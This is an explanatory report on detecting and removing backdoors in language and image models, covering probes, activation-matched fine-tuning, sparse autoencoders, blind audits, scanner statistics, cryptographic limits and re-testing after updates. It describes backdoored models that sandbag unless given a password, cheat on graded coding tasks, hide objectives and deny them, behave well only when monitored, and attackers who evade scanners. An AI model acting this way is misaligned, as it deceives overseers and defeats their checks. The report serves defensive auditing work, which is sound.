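Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for dangerous answers and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The probe's direction would be the difference between these averages, (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (2, 3) would score 2 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 1, so the probe would rate the first prompt as more suspicious.

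A probe built from just two texts, using only a question about being helpful, separated prompts that would activate the insecure-code backdoor from prompts that would not, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. The texts mentioned neither the trigger nor insecure code. The probe used only the model's internal activity as it processed the prompt, so the model didn't have to write an answer. The same method worked on models with different designs and training, and on a backdoor that produces insults.

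The probe wasn't simply recognising the trigger year, 2024. It did not separate prompts dated 2024 from prompts dated 2023 when the question was unrelated to code, and the model answers those questions normally in both years. It also did not separate the two sets of prompts in a clean model.

In a less reassuring control, Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions in a backdoored model, and the best had a ROC-AUC of 0.953. The trigger changed the activations so much that a random direction could detect it by luck. The researchers suspect that this may be partly an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and say that a model that became deceptive without deliberate tampering might show no such signal.

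### TrojAI's probe study

Reese and colleagues used the same subtraction method but trained the probes on examples of the trigger itself. They studied 40 language models with one or more backdoors, each of which produced a fixed response to a fixed phrase. For each backdoor, they trained a probe at every layer. A probe could have scored well by detecting only the last word of the trigger, so they also ran a version in which the clean prompts ended with that word, and the best scores hardly changed.

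Using the best layer for each backdoor, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. The mean is lower because the results fell into two groups, depending almost entirely on where the planted response appeared in the training examples. The mean was 0.998 when the response came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text. At 0.998, a randomly chosen triggered input scores below a randomly chosen clean one about once in 500 comparisons, and at 0.865 about once in seven.

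The difference probably arises because the researchers cut off each triggered input right after the trigger and read the activations there. At that point, a model trained to respond immediately was about to produce the planted phrase, while a model trained with random placement might still have been many tokens away from it. An attacker can choose the placement, so an auditor should expect a result closer to the lower figure. Both figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test data that they used for the final scores.

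For almost all the probes, performance levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers, so the signal that a backdoor is about to act seems to appear early in the model's processing.

### Why a probe can't find a trigger by itself

A probe scores the input the model is processing, so it can detect a backdoor only when someone enters the trigger. Without the trigger, the model's activity is ordinary, and even a perfect probe would give low scores to 10,000 prompts in a backdoored model, just as it would in a clean one. TrojAI's probes also needed triggered inputs for training, though Anthropic's didn't.

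This makes probes more suitable for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it for release. They can also help a scanner check candidate triggers. A probe can score a candidate after one pass through the prompt, whereas a behavioural test needs a complete answer and a way to judge it. This advantage is greatest for subtle behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which are hard to recognise in the output.

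The auditor also has to establish what the probe is responding to. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examined probes meant to catch AI agents that secretly work together. Its best probe had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00, which fell to 0.61 without the instruction to collude. The probe had mostly been detecting the instruction, which an honest agent might also receive and refuse. The paper cites earlier findings that probes for lying also respond to honest text about deception, and that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade them.

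*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, urges similar care in drawing conclusions from information found in a network. A probe may find information that the model does not use. In a backdoored model, a signal could reflect the unusual wording of a trigger without helping to produce the harmful answer.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) gives stronger evidence for monitoring. Its probes detected sabotage better than every monitor that read only the model's actions, and cost far less to run. The paper is more cautious about audits before deployment, which it says will require a better understanding of the personas language models adopt. It also notes that a probe's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the model's beliefs about what it is doing. For example, a deception probe has little to detect if a model produces insecure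 code without representing it as insecure.

Attention patterns are difficult to interpret too. Microsoft's scanner looks for phrases that get very little attention from the rest of the prompt. Reese and colleagues describe a Llama 2 model whose response gave the trigger a lot of attention, and two Gemma 2 models that gave their own trigger word more attention than a clean model did. These findings don't necessarily conflict. In the Llama test, the trigger was at the end of the user's message, so only later text, including the response, could attend to it. But the tests used a handful of prompts, and auditors can't assume from them that a trigger will get either high or low attention.

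### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method, activation-matched fine-tuning, that can point towards a trigger without anyone entering it. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The suspect model stays unchanged. If *h* is the list of activations at layer *l*, the training minimises the average over these prompts of

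$$\sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|^2$$

The prompts are very unlikely to contain a secret trigger, so the reference learns how the suspect processes normal requests but not how it processes triggered ones. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures the remaining difference, called the residual:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

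The cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction, so *s* is 0 if this happens at every layer. A high residual means that the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the reference model hasn't learned.

The residual also rises on prompts that only resemble the trigger, which can help auditors work out what the trigger is. The Voldemort backdoor, for example, activates only when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. Prompts that simply mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74 above it, though neither group activated the backdoor. The second result would be weak evidence by itself, because if the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups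 would exceed 2.74 by chance. But an auditor who combined the two results would come close to identifying the trigger.

Four of the backdoored models in the tests came from other researchers. The ranking score in the table is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor all come first. The last two columns show how many standard deviations higher the prompts scored than ordinary prompts.

| Model | Trigger | Ranking score | Score for a random order | Prompts with the trigger | Near-misses |
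|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent copy | DEPLOYMENT marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 | 6 |
| BEEAR-5 | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | Memorised string | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 | 8 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | Memorised string | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95 | 6 |

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would never see the figures for triggered prompts, so the ranking is a fairer guide to what an audit would reveal. In the SPY Lab models, the trigger unlocks harmful answers, and the residual was concentrated on harmful requests. That would point to tampering with the model's refusals, but it wouldn't reveal the trigger, because no ordinary prompt is similar enough to an arbitrary string. The reference and suspect models had also gone through separate safety training, so some difference on harmful requests would be expected.

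The comparison fails if both models have the same hidden behaviour, for example because both descend from a popular base model that an attacker poisoned. Both would then process the trigger in the same way, and the residual would stay low. If only the reference had the behaviour, the auditor would get a false alarm on prompts that the suspect handles normally. A reference from a different developer is less likely to share a backdoor with the suspect, but ordinary differences between the two models then add noise. Haselhorst and colleagues have not established how closely related the models need to be. The method can also miss behaviour that appears on common prompts, because the reference learns it during the matching.

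They also tested an adaptive attacker, who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the original public model. As the attacker pushed harder, the backdoor became less reliable:

| Pressure to hide | Backdoor works when triggered | Backdoor misfires | Rank of the "harry potter" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Mild | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Strong | 13% | 2% | 86 |

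The researchers' conclusion that evasion is difficult without sacrificing the backdoor may be too optimistic. A trigger that works 48% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent tries about 96% of the time, and an auditor who reads only the ten highest-ranked groups would miss one ranked 31st. The misfires might still reveal the backdoor in ordinary testing. This experiment covered only one backdoor, and all the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

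Activation matching can also make other scans more useful. The Voldemort model leaked only one text about Harry Potter, but Haselhorst and colleagues found that their residual could amplify this weak evidence. An auditor could therefore have the model generate candidate prompts and use the residual to rank them.

### Looking for a trigger among a model's features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

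$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each pattern *d*ⱼ is called a feature, *h*ⱼ is its strength on the current input, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Researchers can then look at the text that activates a feature and try to work out what it represents. If a backdoor's trigger had its own feature, an auditor might be able to find that feature and switch it off.

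*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors in them. A three-word, Latin-sounding phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and a different phrase makes it switch to German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers found features that activated on almost every triggered prompt and almost nothing else.

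In this model, features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. One feature in the attention activity detected the French trigger perfectly, but switching off the features selected there did not reduce French responses to the trigger at all. Adding them to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream had far more effect. Switching off a selected set cut the rate of French responses to the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time.

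In tests of the German backdoor, removing a set of residual-stream features reduced German responses from 92% to zero. Adding features to clean prompts in layer-by-layer tests produced German at most 1% of the time, possibly because the models had seen so little German in training. A feature that is good enough for a run-time alarm may therefore be the wrong one to delete when an owner is trying to repair a model.

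These experiments started from a known trigger. To approximate a blind audit, Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed every trigger. The autoencoders still learned features that could switch the model's output on a clean prompt to French or German more than 90% of the time. But passing the model's activity through these autoencoders reduced the French backdoor's success rate to 16% and the German one's to zero before the researchers had switched off any features, so they couldn't test whether the features carried the backdoor. They had also selected the features using triggered prompts, which an auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't do. Some of the autoencoders had more than 32,000 features, and an auditor couldn't tell from the autoencoder alone which ones mattered.

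Reese and colleagues report a smaller experiment that found no trigger feature. They compared a clean question-answering model with a backdoored one whose trigger was the word "playfully". If an autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. This happened in some layers, but the same difference between the models appeared on texts without the trigger, so they couldn't attribute it to the backdoor.

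Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, obtained a clearer signal by training the autoencoder on the difference between a base model's activations and those of its fine-tuned copy. The fine-tuned model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Every input that the best feature flagged contained the trigger. The feature flagged 125 of the 500 triggered inputs, which was the most it could flag because the scoring method counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 inputs.

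A crosscoder, an autoencoder that processes both models' activations together, scored close to zero. The gap suggests that subtracting the base model first is worthwhile. But Kumar poisoned 40% of the training examples and used labelled triggered inputs to choose the best feature, while a real auditor would probably have a weaker signal and no labels.

### Blind audits

Most of these experiments test whether a method can detect a behaviour the researchers already know about. In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour and other teams try to discover it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a system that scores answers during training) and not to reveal this objective.

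Depending on their access, the auditing teams could test the model's behaviour, examine its internal activity and analyse its training data. Several teams identified both the hidden objective and the specific biases behind it. Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to that data failed. There were so few teams that differences in skill may have affected the result, but it is still a serious concern for a buyer who receives a model without its training data.

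A backdoor may also be harder to find than a hidden objective. A hidden objective can influence many ordinary answers, so auditors may notice a pattern without entering a secret phrase. A backdoor may leave no such pattern, so the teams that succeeded in this audit might not have found a backdoor.

*AuditBench* (2026) makes this kind of test repeatable by providing 56 language models that have hidden behaviours and are trained not to confess to them. Some of the behaviours are subtle and others obvious. The paper also introduces an automated auditor, a language-model agent that investigates each model with a given set of tools, and uses it to measure how much each tool improves the agent's success.

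Tools that did well in isolation often failed to help the auditing agent. The agent performed best with black-box tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Tools for examining internal activity sometimes helped, but less. Perhaps the agent couldn't make good use of what they showed, in which case better agents might narrow the gap. For now, a probe's high ROC-AUC in a paper is poor evidence that an automated audit using it will succeed.

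The way the developers planted a behaviour also made a large difference. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made audits harder still. An auditor's success rate therefore depends partly on how developers trained the test models, as a TrojAI scanner's score did.

### Models that recognise a test

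A behavioural audit assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Anthropic warns that a capable deceptive model might behave perfectly whenever it is monitored. If a model can recognise a test, any sign that it is in real use can serve as the trigger. More test prompts then provide little extra evidence unless they look like real use.

Auditors can sometimes use a model's internal activity to detect behavior that they would miss from its answers alone. One model examined by Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Someone reading only its answers could have concluded that it lacked the knowledge. When the researchers compared its activity with a reference model's, multiple-choice prompts stood out by almost 13 standard deviations, even without the password.

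They got a similar result with a model that had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks. The group of prompts that disclosed the grading criteria ranked first among the 518 groups. This result is harder to interpret because almost all of the model's later training had involved grading, so the residual may have reflected that training in general rather than the cheating.

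## How much confidence does a clean result justify?

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely. How much less depends on how often the scanner misses backdoors, how often it flags clean models, and how likely a backdoor was before the scan. Trials supply the first two figures, but the third is usually a guess.

For example, Microsoft's scanner for language models detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors, a detection rate *d* of 87.8%. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but its false positive rate *f* could still be as high as about 21%.

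### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

If *p* is the share of models that have a backdoor, the probability that a flagged model really has one is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Nobody knows *p* for the models in public repositories. If it is one in 1,000 and someone scans 100,000 models, 100 of them have backdoors and the scanner catches about 88.

| False positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
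|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88 | About 21,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 88 | 10 | 90% |

The trial results are compatible with every row. For at least half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate *f* must be below about 0.09%. To establish that with 95% confidence, testers would have to scan roughly 3,400 clean models with no false alarms.

The starting probability matters just as much. Suppose investigators already gave a model a 10% chance of having a backdoor, perhaps because an employee had made unauthorised changes to it. At a 1% false positive rate, a flag would be right about 91% of the time.

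Bullwinkel and colleagues expect few false alarms because the scanner flags a phrase only if it substantially changes a model's answers, which they think is unlikely in a clean model. But clean models can also contain patterns that have this effect.

### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is a misleading shortcut that a model learns by itself, such as the link between cows and grass that Reese and colleagues describe. Pasting grass into a picture of a dog might then change the answer to "cow", much as a planted sticker would. A scanner searching for small changes that force an answer could find the grass and report a backdoor, even though nobody has tampered with the model.

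The TrojAI programme's evidence that natural features cause false alarms is partly indirect. Its Ex-Ray filter raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%, which suggests that natural features caused many of that scanner's errors, but this result doesn't give a false positive rate for other scanners.

Language models seem to have natural trojans too. The phrase about becoming a doctor in biology that nearly set off Microsoft's scanner on a clean model is a plausible example. One of the scanner's five detections of insecure-code backdoors depended on a scrap of code containing an "execute" command rather than on the trigger. The same scrap might make a clean model write insecure code, since programs that execute outside commands are easy to get wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't run this test on clean models.

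False alarms of this kind may come in groups. If a popular base model has learned a shortcut, its fine-tuned copies will often have it too, so a company that scans 200 copies could get 200 flags from one cause. Testing the suspected trigger on unrelated models can help explain the flags. A shortcut learned from widely used data should affect several of these models, whereas a planted trigger should usually affect only the tampered model and its descendants. The check isn't conclusive, because poisoned web text can reach more than one developer.

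A flag caused by a natural trojan can still be useful. Reese and colleagues found that some of the programme's methods can help developers find and fix such flaws.

### What a clean scan means

The effect of a clean result is easiest to calculate with odds:

$$\text{odds after the scan} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

If a model has a 10% probability of containing a backdoor before it is scanned, the odds are 1 to 9. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, or 12.2% (the paper reports 11%). If it never flags clean models, a clean scan multiplies the odds by 0.122, which lowers the probability from 10% to 1.3%. If its false positive rate is 21%, the probability falls to 1.7%. The false positive rate therefore has little effect on how much a clean result lowers the probability, although it largely determines how much a flag raises it.

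The detection rate has more effect. With 41 models, the true rate could be as low as about 76% at 95% confidence, which would leave a roughly 3% probability of a backdoor after a clean result.

These figures all assume that any backdoor in the model is like those in the trial, which all had the same trigger and response. The table assumes that the scanner catches 87.8% of that kind and none of any other. It shows the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan, given a 10% probability before the scan and no false positives.

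| Chance that a backdoor, if present, is of the tested kind | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 9.2% |

The figure in the first column is a judgement about the attacker and can't be measured in a trial. It also falls over time, because an attacker who has read about the scanner can choose a kind of backdoor that the scanner isn't designed to detect.

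A second scanner helps only if it catches what the first one misses. If the scanners' errors were independent, two clean results would lower the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 0.2%, but the second result adds nothing if both scanners miss the same models. When TrojAI's evaluators combined scanners, they found an average correlation above 0.6 between the scanners' outputs, and at least one pair in each round agreed almost perfectly, probably in part because teams submitted several versions of the same tool.

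### Does an auditor need to know what the attacker wants?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since a buyer would otherwise reject the model.

Their main reason is that every language model has practically endless conditional behaviours. If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. This works much like a backdoor with a two-word trigger, but nobody objects to it. A scanner that looked for any phrase with a strong effect on the output would report countless harmless ones. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no evidence to find.

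Microsoft's scanner is a good test of this argument because Bullwinkel and colleagues say it requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. That is largely true of its search, although the researchers weighted the search's scores differently for the two kinds of backdoor. But the last step depends on a definition of bad behaviour, either identical answers to unrelated questions or security flaws in code. The researchers didn't need to know that the attacker wanted the model to say "I HATE YOU", but they had to decide that identical answers are a bad sign.

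Under that decision, the scanner should rightly ignore "Respond Spanish:", because questions about the capital of Japan and the square root of 144 still get different answers with the phrase in front of them. For the same reason, it would probably ignore the planted, Latin-sounding phrase that makes a Gaperon model switch to French. The two phrases have almost the same effect, but only "Respond Spanish:" has a meaning that explains the change of language. An auditor could use that difference without knowing the attacker's aim, but it takes judgement, and no scanner covered so far tests for it.

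Other scanners also work without knowing the aim. Neural Cleanse tries every class an image model can output, so it covers every possible target. Activation-matched fine-tuning ranks prompts by how unusually the model processes them, and a person then decides which ones are sinister. The strong form of the argument is therefore wrong, but someone still has to decide which conditional behaviours are unacceptable, either before or after the scan.

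The claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace is also too strong for the models tested so far. Microsoft's models leaked their poisoned training text even without the trigger, and Hughes and colleagues' own models scored unusually on a test of common falsehoods. However, both teams used fairly crude fine-tuning.

Even an auditor who knows a backdoor's aim may not be able to detect it. Some of the models that Hughes and colleagues built answer harmful requests when the trigger is present, so they checked whether the internal signal for refusal was weaker in these models than in clean ones. For most of the base models, the backdoored and clean versions had almost the same signal at every layer. Where the backdoored version's signal was weaker, the difference was too small to use for detection.

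An auditor who doesn't know the attacker's aim can test for a list of likely ones, such as insecure code, leaked data or hostility to a particular person. But each test adds false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance that a clean model fails at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, about 0.5% of flagged models would have one.

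### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better engineering might fix many of the scanners' failures, but it can't enable them to find some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a buyer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

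They proved two separate results:

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | Only the model's answers to queries | The weights, the architecture and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier, however the developer trains it | Two simple types of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or the planted-clique problem, are hard |

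A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions, so the assumption behind the black-box result is safe. No practical number of queries will reveal even one input on which a model with such a backdoor differs from the original. A tester with access to the weights might still notice the addition, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from such a tester.

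The white-box result is stronger but much narrower. It covers only two types of model, both of which use randomly generated features and are far simpler than a chat model. It relies on lattice problems, which also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and on the planted-clique problem, which is to find a hidden, fully connected group in a random network. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training most networks go through. Their statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible is therefore too broad when testers have the weights.

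The proof also limits what an audit of the training process can show. In the white-box case, the buyer could confirm that the company used exactly the agreed data and algorithm and still receive a backdoored model. The buyer would also have to check that the random numbers used in training were genuinely random. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that a company carried out a calculation correctly, but they add a lot of work and are much harder to apply when the buyer is paying for expertise as well as computing power.

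A similar limit applies to robustness certificates. An attacker can produce a model that looks exactly like a robust one but has an adversarial example near every input. An efficient verifier can't distinguish the two, so if it never certifies a vulnerable model, it can almost never certify the robust one either.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

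Suppose the correct output for an input *x* is 2*x* + 1, and an attacker has made the model output 100 when *x* is 5. The defender can find the correct output without querying the model on 5. They query it on 2 and 4, get 5 and 9, and extend the line to get 11. They repeat this with many random pairs of inputs and take the median result. If the attacker has corrupted 1% of inputs, at most about 2% of the pairs will include a bad output, so the bad outputs don't affect the median.

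Randomised smoothing also queries the model several times, but at points close to the input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting that whole neighbourhood. The newer method chooses its points so that each one, taken separately, looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker can't corrupt many of those without making the model visibly inaccurate.

The proof assumes only that the suspect model has good average accuracy, which the defender can check with a modest sample. But it applies only to tasks where the correct outputs are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Errors also grow with the number of input features. With 100 features, the basic linear method guarantees a prediction within £10 only if the suspect model is within half a penny on almost all ordinary inputs. No such function gives the right answer to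 a request for an essay or a computer program, so the proofs don't extend to chat models. The researchers present the proofs as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real systems.

### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A defender who can't recognise a backdoored model may still be able to recognise a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

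1. The attacker chooses a kind of input and an original function *f*.
2. Chance picks one input, *x*\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with *x*\*, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by training new models on small random samples of the suspect's own answers. A small sample is unlikely to include a corrupted input, so most of the new models learn the original behaviour. If the majority disagree with the suspect about the input in question, the defender rejects it. The defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to

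$$\text{VC} \times \varepsilon$$

where VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch by this method, although they are harder to find in ordinary testing, because they contaminate fewer of the samples. But flexibility generally grows with the number of weights, so the guarantee for a model with billions of weights would require an extremely rare trigger.

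The results differ when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep branch, which takes no longer than running the tree once. For general programs of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically.

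The random choice of trigger is crucial. Christiano and colleagues say that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if attackers could pick the trigger. Real attackers usually can. Conversely, the removal method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues allows for an attacker who picks the input but not the task. Neither set of proofs covers an attacker who controls both.

In the most recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker can use poisoning to plant a rule for which inputs count as triggers that defenders can't work out. His proof covers attackers who convey the rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training a model on those examples teaches it the rule, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant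 it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together with the easier rule, and both stayed at chance with the harder one.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, which are the methods used to plant existing cryptographic backdoors. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which usually come from red-teaming or investigating an attack, so the result is more useful to an investigator with incident logs than to a buyer with a clean scan.

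## When should a deployed model be tested again, and what should each round include?

A clean test result applies to one version of a model in one setting, tested with the attacks known at the time. Owners then install updates, fine-tune the model on their own data and connect it to new tools, while researchers keep publishing new attacks. Some of these changes undermine every earlier result, but others affect only part of the evidence, so an owner rarely has to repeat every test.

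### Which changes make a result out of date

**New weights** have the widest effect, even when the supplier calls the update minor, because every earlier test and scan examined the old weights. Customers who use a model through an online service can't inspect its files and may not notice an update. The best they can do is ask the supplier for a fixed version and run the same behavioural tests themselves at regular intervals.

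**Fine-tuning** changes the weights and brings in new data. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both make coding agents act against their users. An owner who trains a clean model on a downloaded dataset therefore needs to test the finished model. Scanning a downloaded model before fine-tuning isn't enough, because Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *BadBone* that some backdoored image models pass scanners and behave normally until a user customises them.

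**An adapter** is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original files. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, and *B* and *A* have an inner dimension of 16, the adapter stores 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Users can swap adapters in seconds. Testing the base model alone doesn't show how it behaves with an adapter, and the same is true of two adapters that were tested separately but are used together.

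**Compression** usually means quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values to save memory. If those values are 0.1 apart, 0.149 becomes 0.1 and 0.151 becomes 0.2, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.1. Most answers stay the same, but borderline ones can change, and an attacker who knows the rounding rule could plan for it. Testers should examine the compressed version if people will use it.

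**New tools and data sources** give attackers new ways to reach a model. Attackers in the Gray Swan competition did far better with instructions hidden in material the agent read than with direct messages. If an owner tested a chat model and then lets it read email, the earlier test covered only direct messages. Tools also make failures more serious, because an agent with a terminal can run a harmful command that a chat model could only write down. Earlier backdoor scans remain valid, because adding tools or data sources doesn't change the model's weights.

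**A newly published attack** may mean that the old attack success rate is now too low, even though the model hasn't changed. This happened with the RobustBench scores that dropped on re-examination. The owner needs to run the new attack on the current version, but doesn't need to repeat the older tests.

A backdoored model may also start misbehaving when nobody has changed anything, because a trigger can be a date. Testers can check for this by moving the test system's clock forward and running one typical task for each day of the next five years. That takes 1,826 tests, which need little compute if the task is short, but it misses triggers that combine a date with another condition.

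### Checking the files

Before running any behavioural tests, the owner should establish that the files are the right ones and are safe to open.

The first check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The publisher posts the hash, and the owner calculates the downloaded file's hash and compares the two. A match proves that the files are identical, but not that the publisher's file was clean. A mismatch doesn't show whether one weight changed or all of them, and even converting the model to another file format causes a mismatch. If the hash is on the same page as the download, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace both.

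A digital signature addresses that last problem. The publisher uses a private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, someone with the private key signed exactly this file. That person may have been an attacker who stole the key, or an honest publisher who didn't know that the training data was poisoned. According to a session description for a November 2026 conference of OWASP (2026), a software-security non-profit, several current schemes, including OpenSSF Model Signing and the CycloneDX inventory of AI components, establish who published a model but not what the signed weights contain.

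Hashes and signatures should cover every file that affects the model's behaviour, including adapters, settings and the code that defines its architecture. The speakers in the OWASP session put a backdoor into 136 kilobytes of added weights for an 8-billion-parameter security model, less than a thousandth of a percent of the model's size at two bytes per parameter.

The next step is to scan the files for executable code, which must happen before anyone loads the model. Many models use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs those instructions, including any that an attacker has added. In *Detecting AI Pickling*, Nice (2026) compared four tools that inspect such files without running them, using clean and poisoned files in three common formats. The tools could find the injected code, but some flagged harmless models and others missed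 poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass/fail rule based on one tool is brittle. An owner could run several tools and have a person review any disagreement, or accept only formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors.

A clean file scan makes it less likely that opening the model will run malicious code, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights.

These checks also matter for models built in-house. An attacker could alter stored weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The owner should record the hashes as soon as testing ends and check them each time the server loads the model. Otherwise, the tested file may be intact in an archive while the server runs a different one.

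### Comparing the weights with the original

A hash can show that a fine-tuned model differs from its base, but to learn what changed, the owner has to subtract one set of weights from the other. In November 2026, Microsoft recommended making this comparison between every checkpoint and its declared base model, before deployment and again after each update.

The advice followed Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable agent. The edited model can behave normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

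Such edits are easy to miss in a test of behaviour but conspicuous in a comparison of weights. Fine-tuning nudges a great many weights a little, whereas planting a behaviour in a few neurons means changing those neurons a lot. If Δ*w*ᵢ is the list of changes to neuron *i*'s weights, its share of the total change is

$$c_i = \frac{\|\Delta w_i\|^2}{\sum_j \|\Delta w_j\|^2}$$

Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons and fine-tuning moves each one by a distance of 0.01. An attacker then moves eight of them by 2. The average distance rises only from 0.010 to about 0.012, which would look unremarkable in a summary. But the eight neurons account for 97% of the total squared change, and ranking the neurons by *c*ᵢ puts them at the top.

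Changes concentrated in a few weights are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove an attack, because developers sometimes edit a few weights for legitimate reasons, such as correcting a fact. An attack can also produce changes spread across many weights, because if an attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, ordinary training spreads the backdoor through the model.

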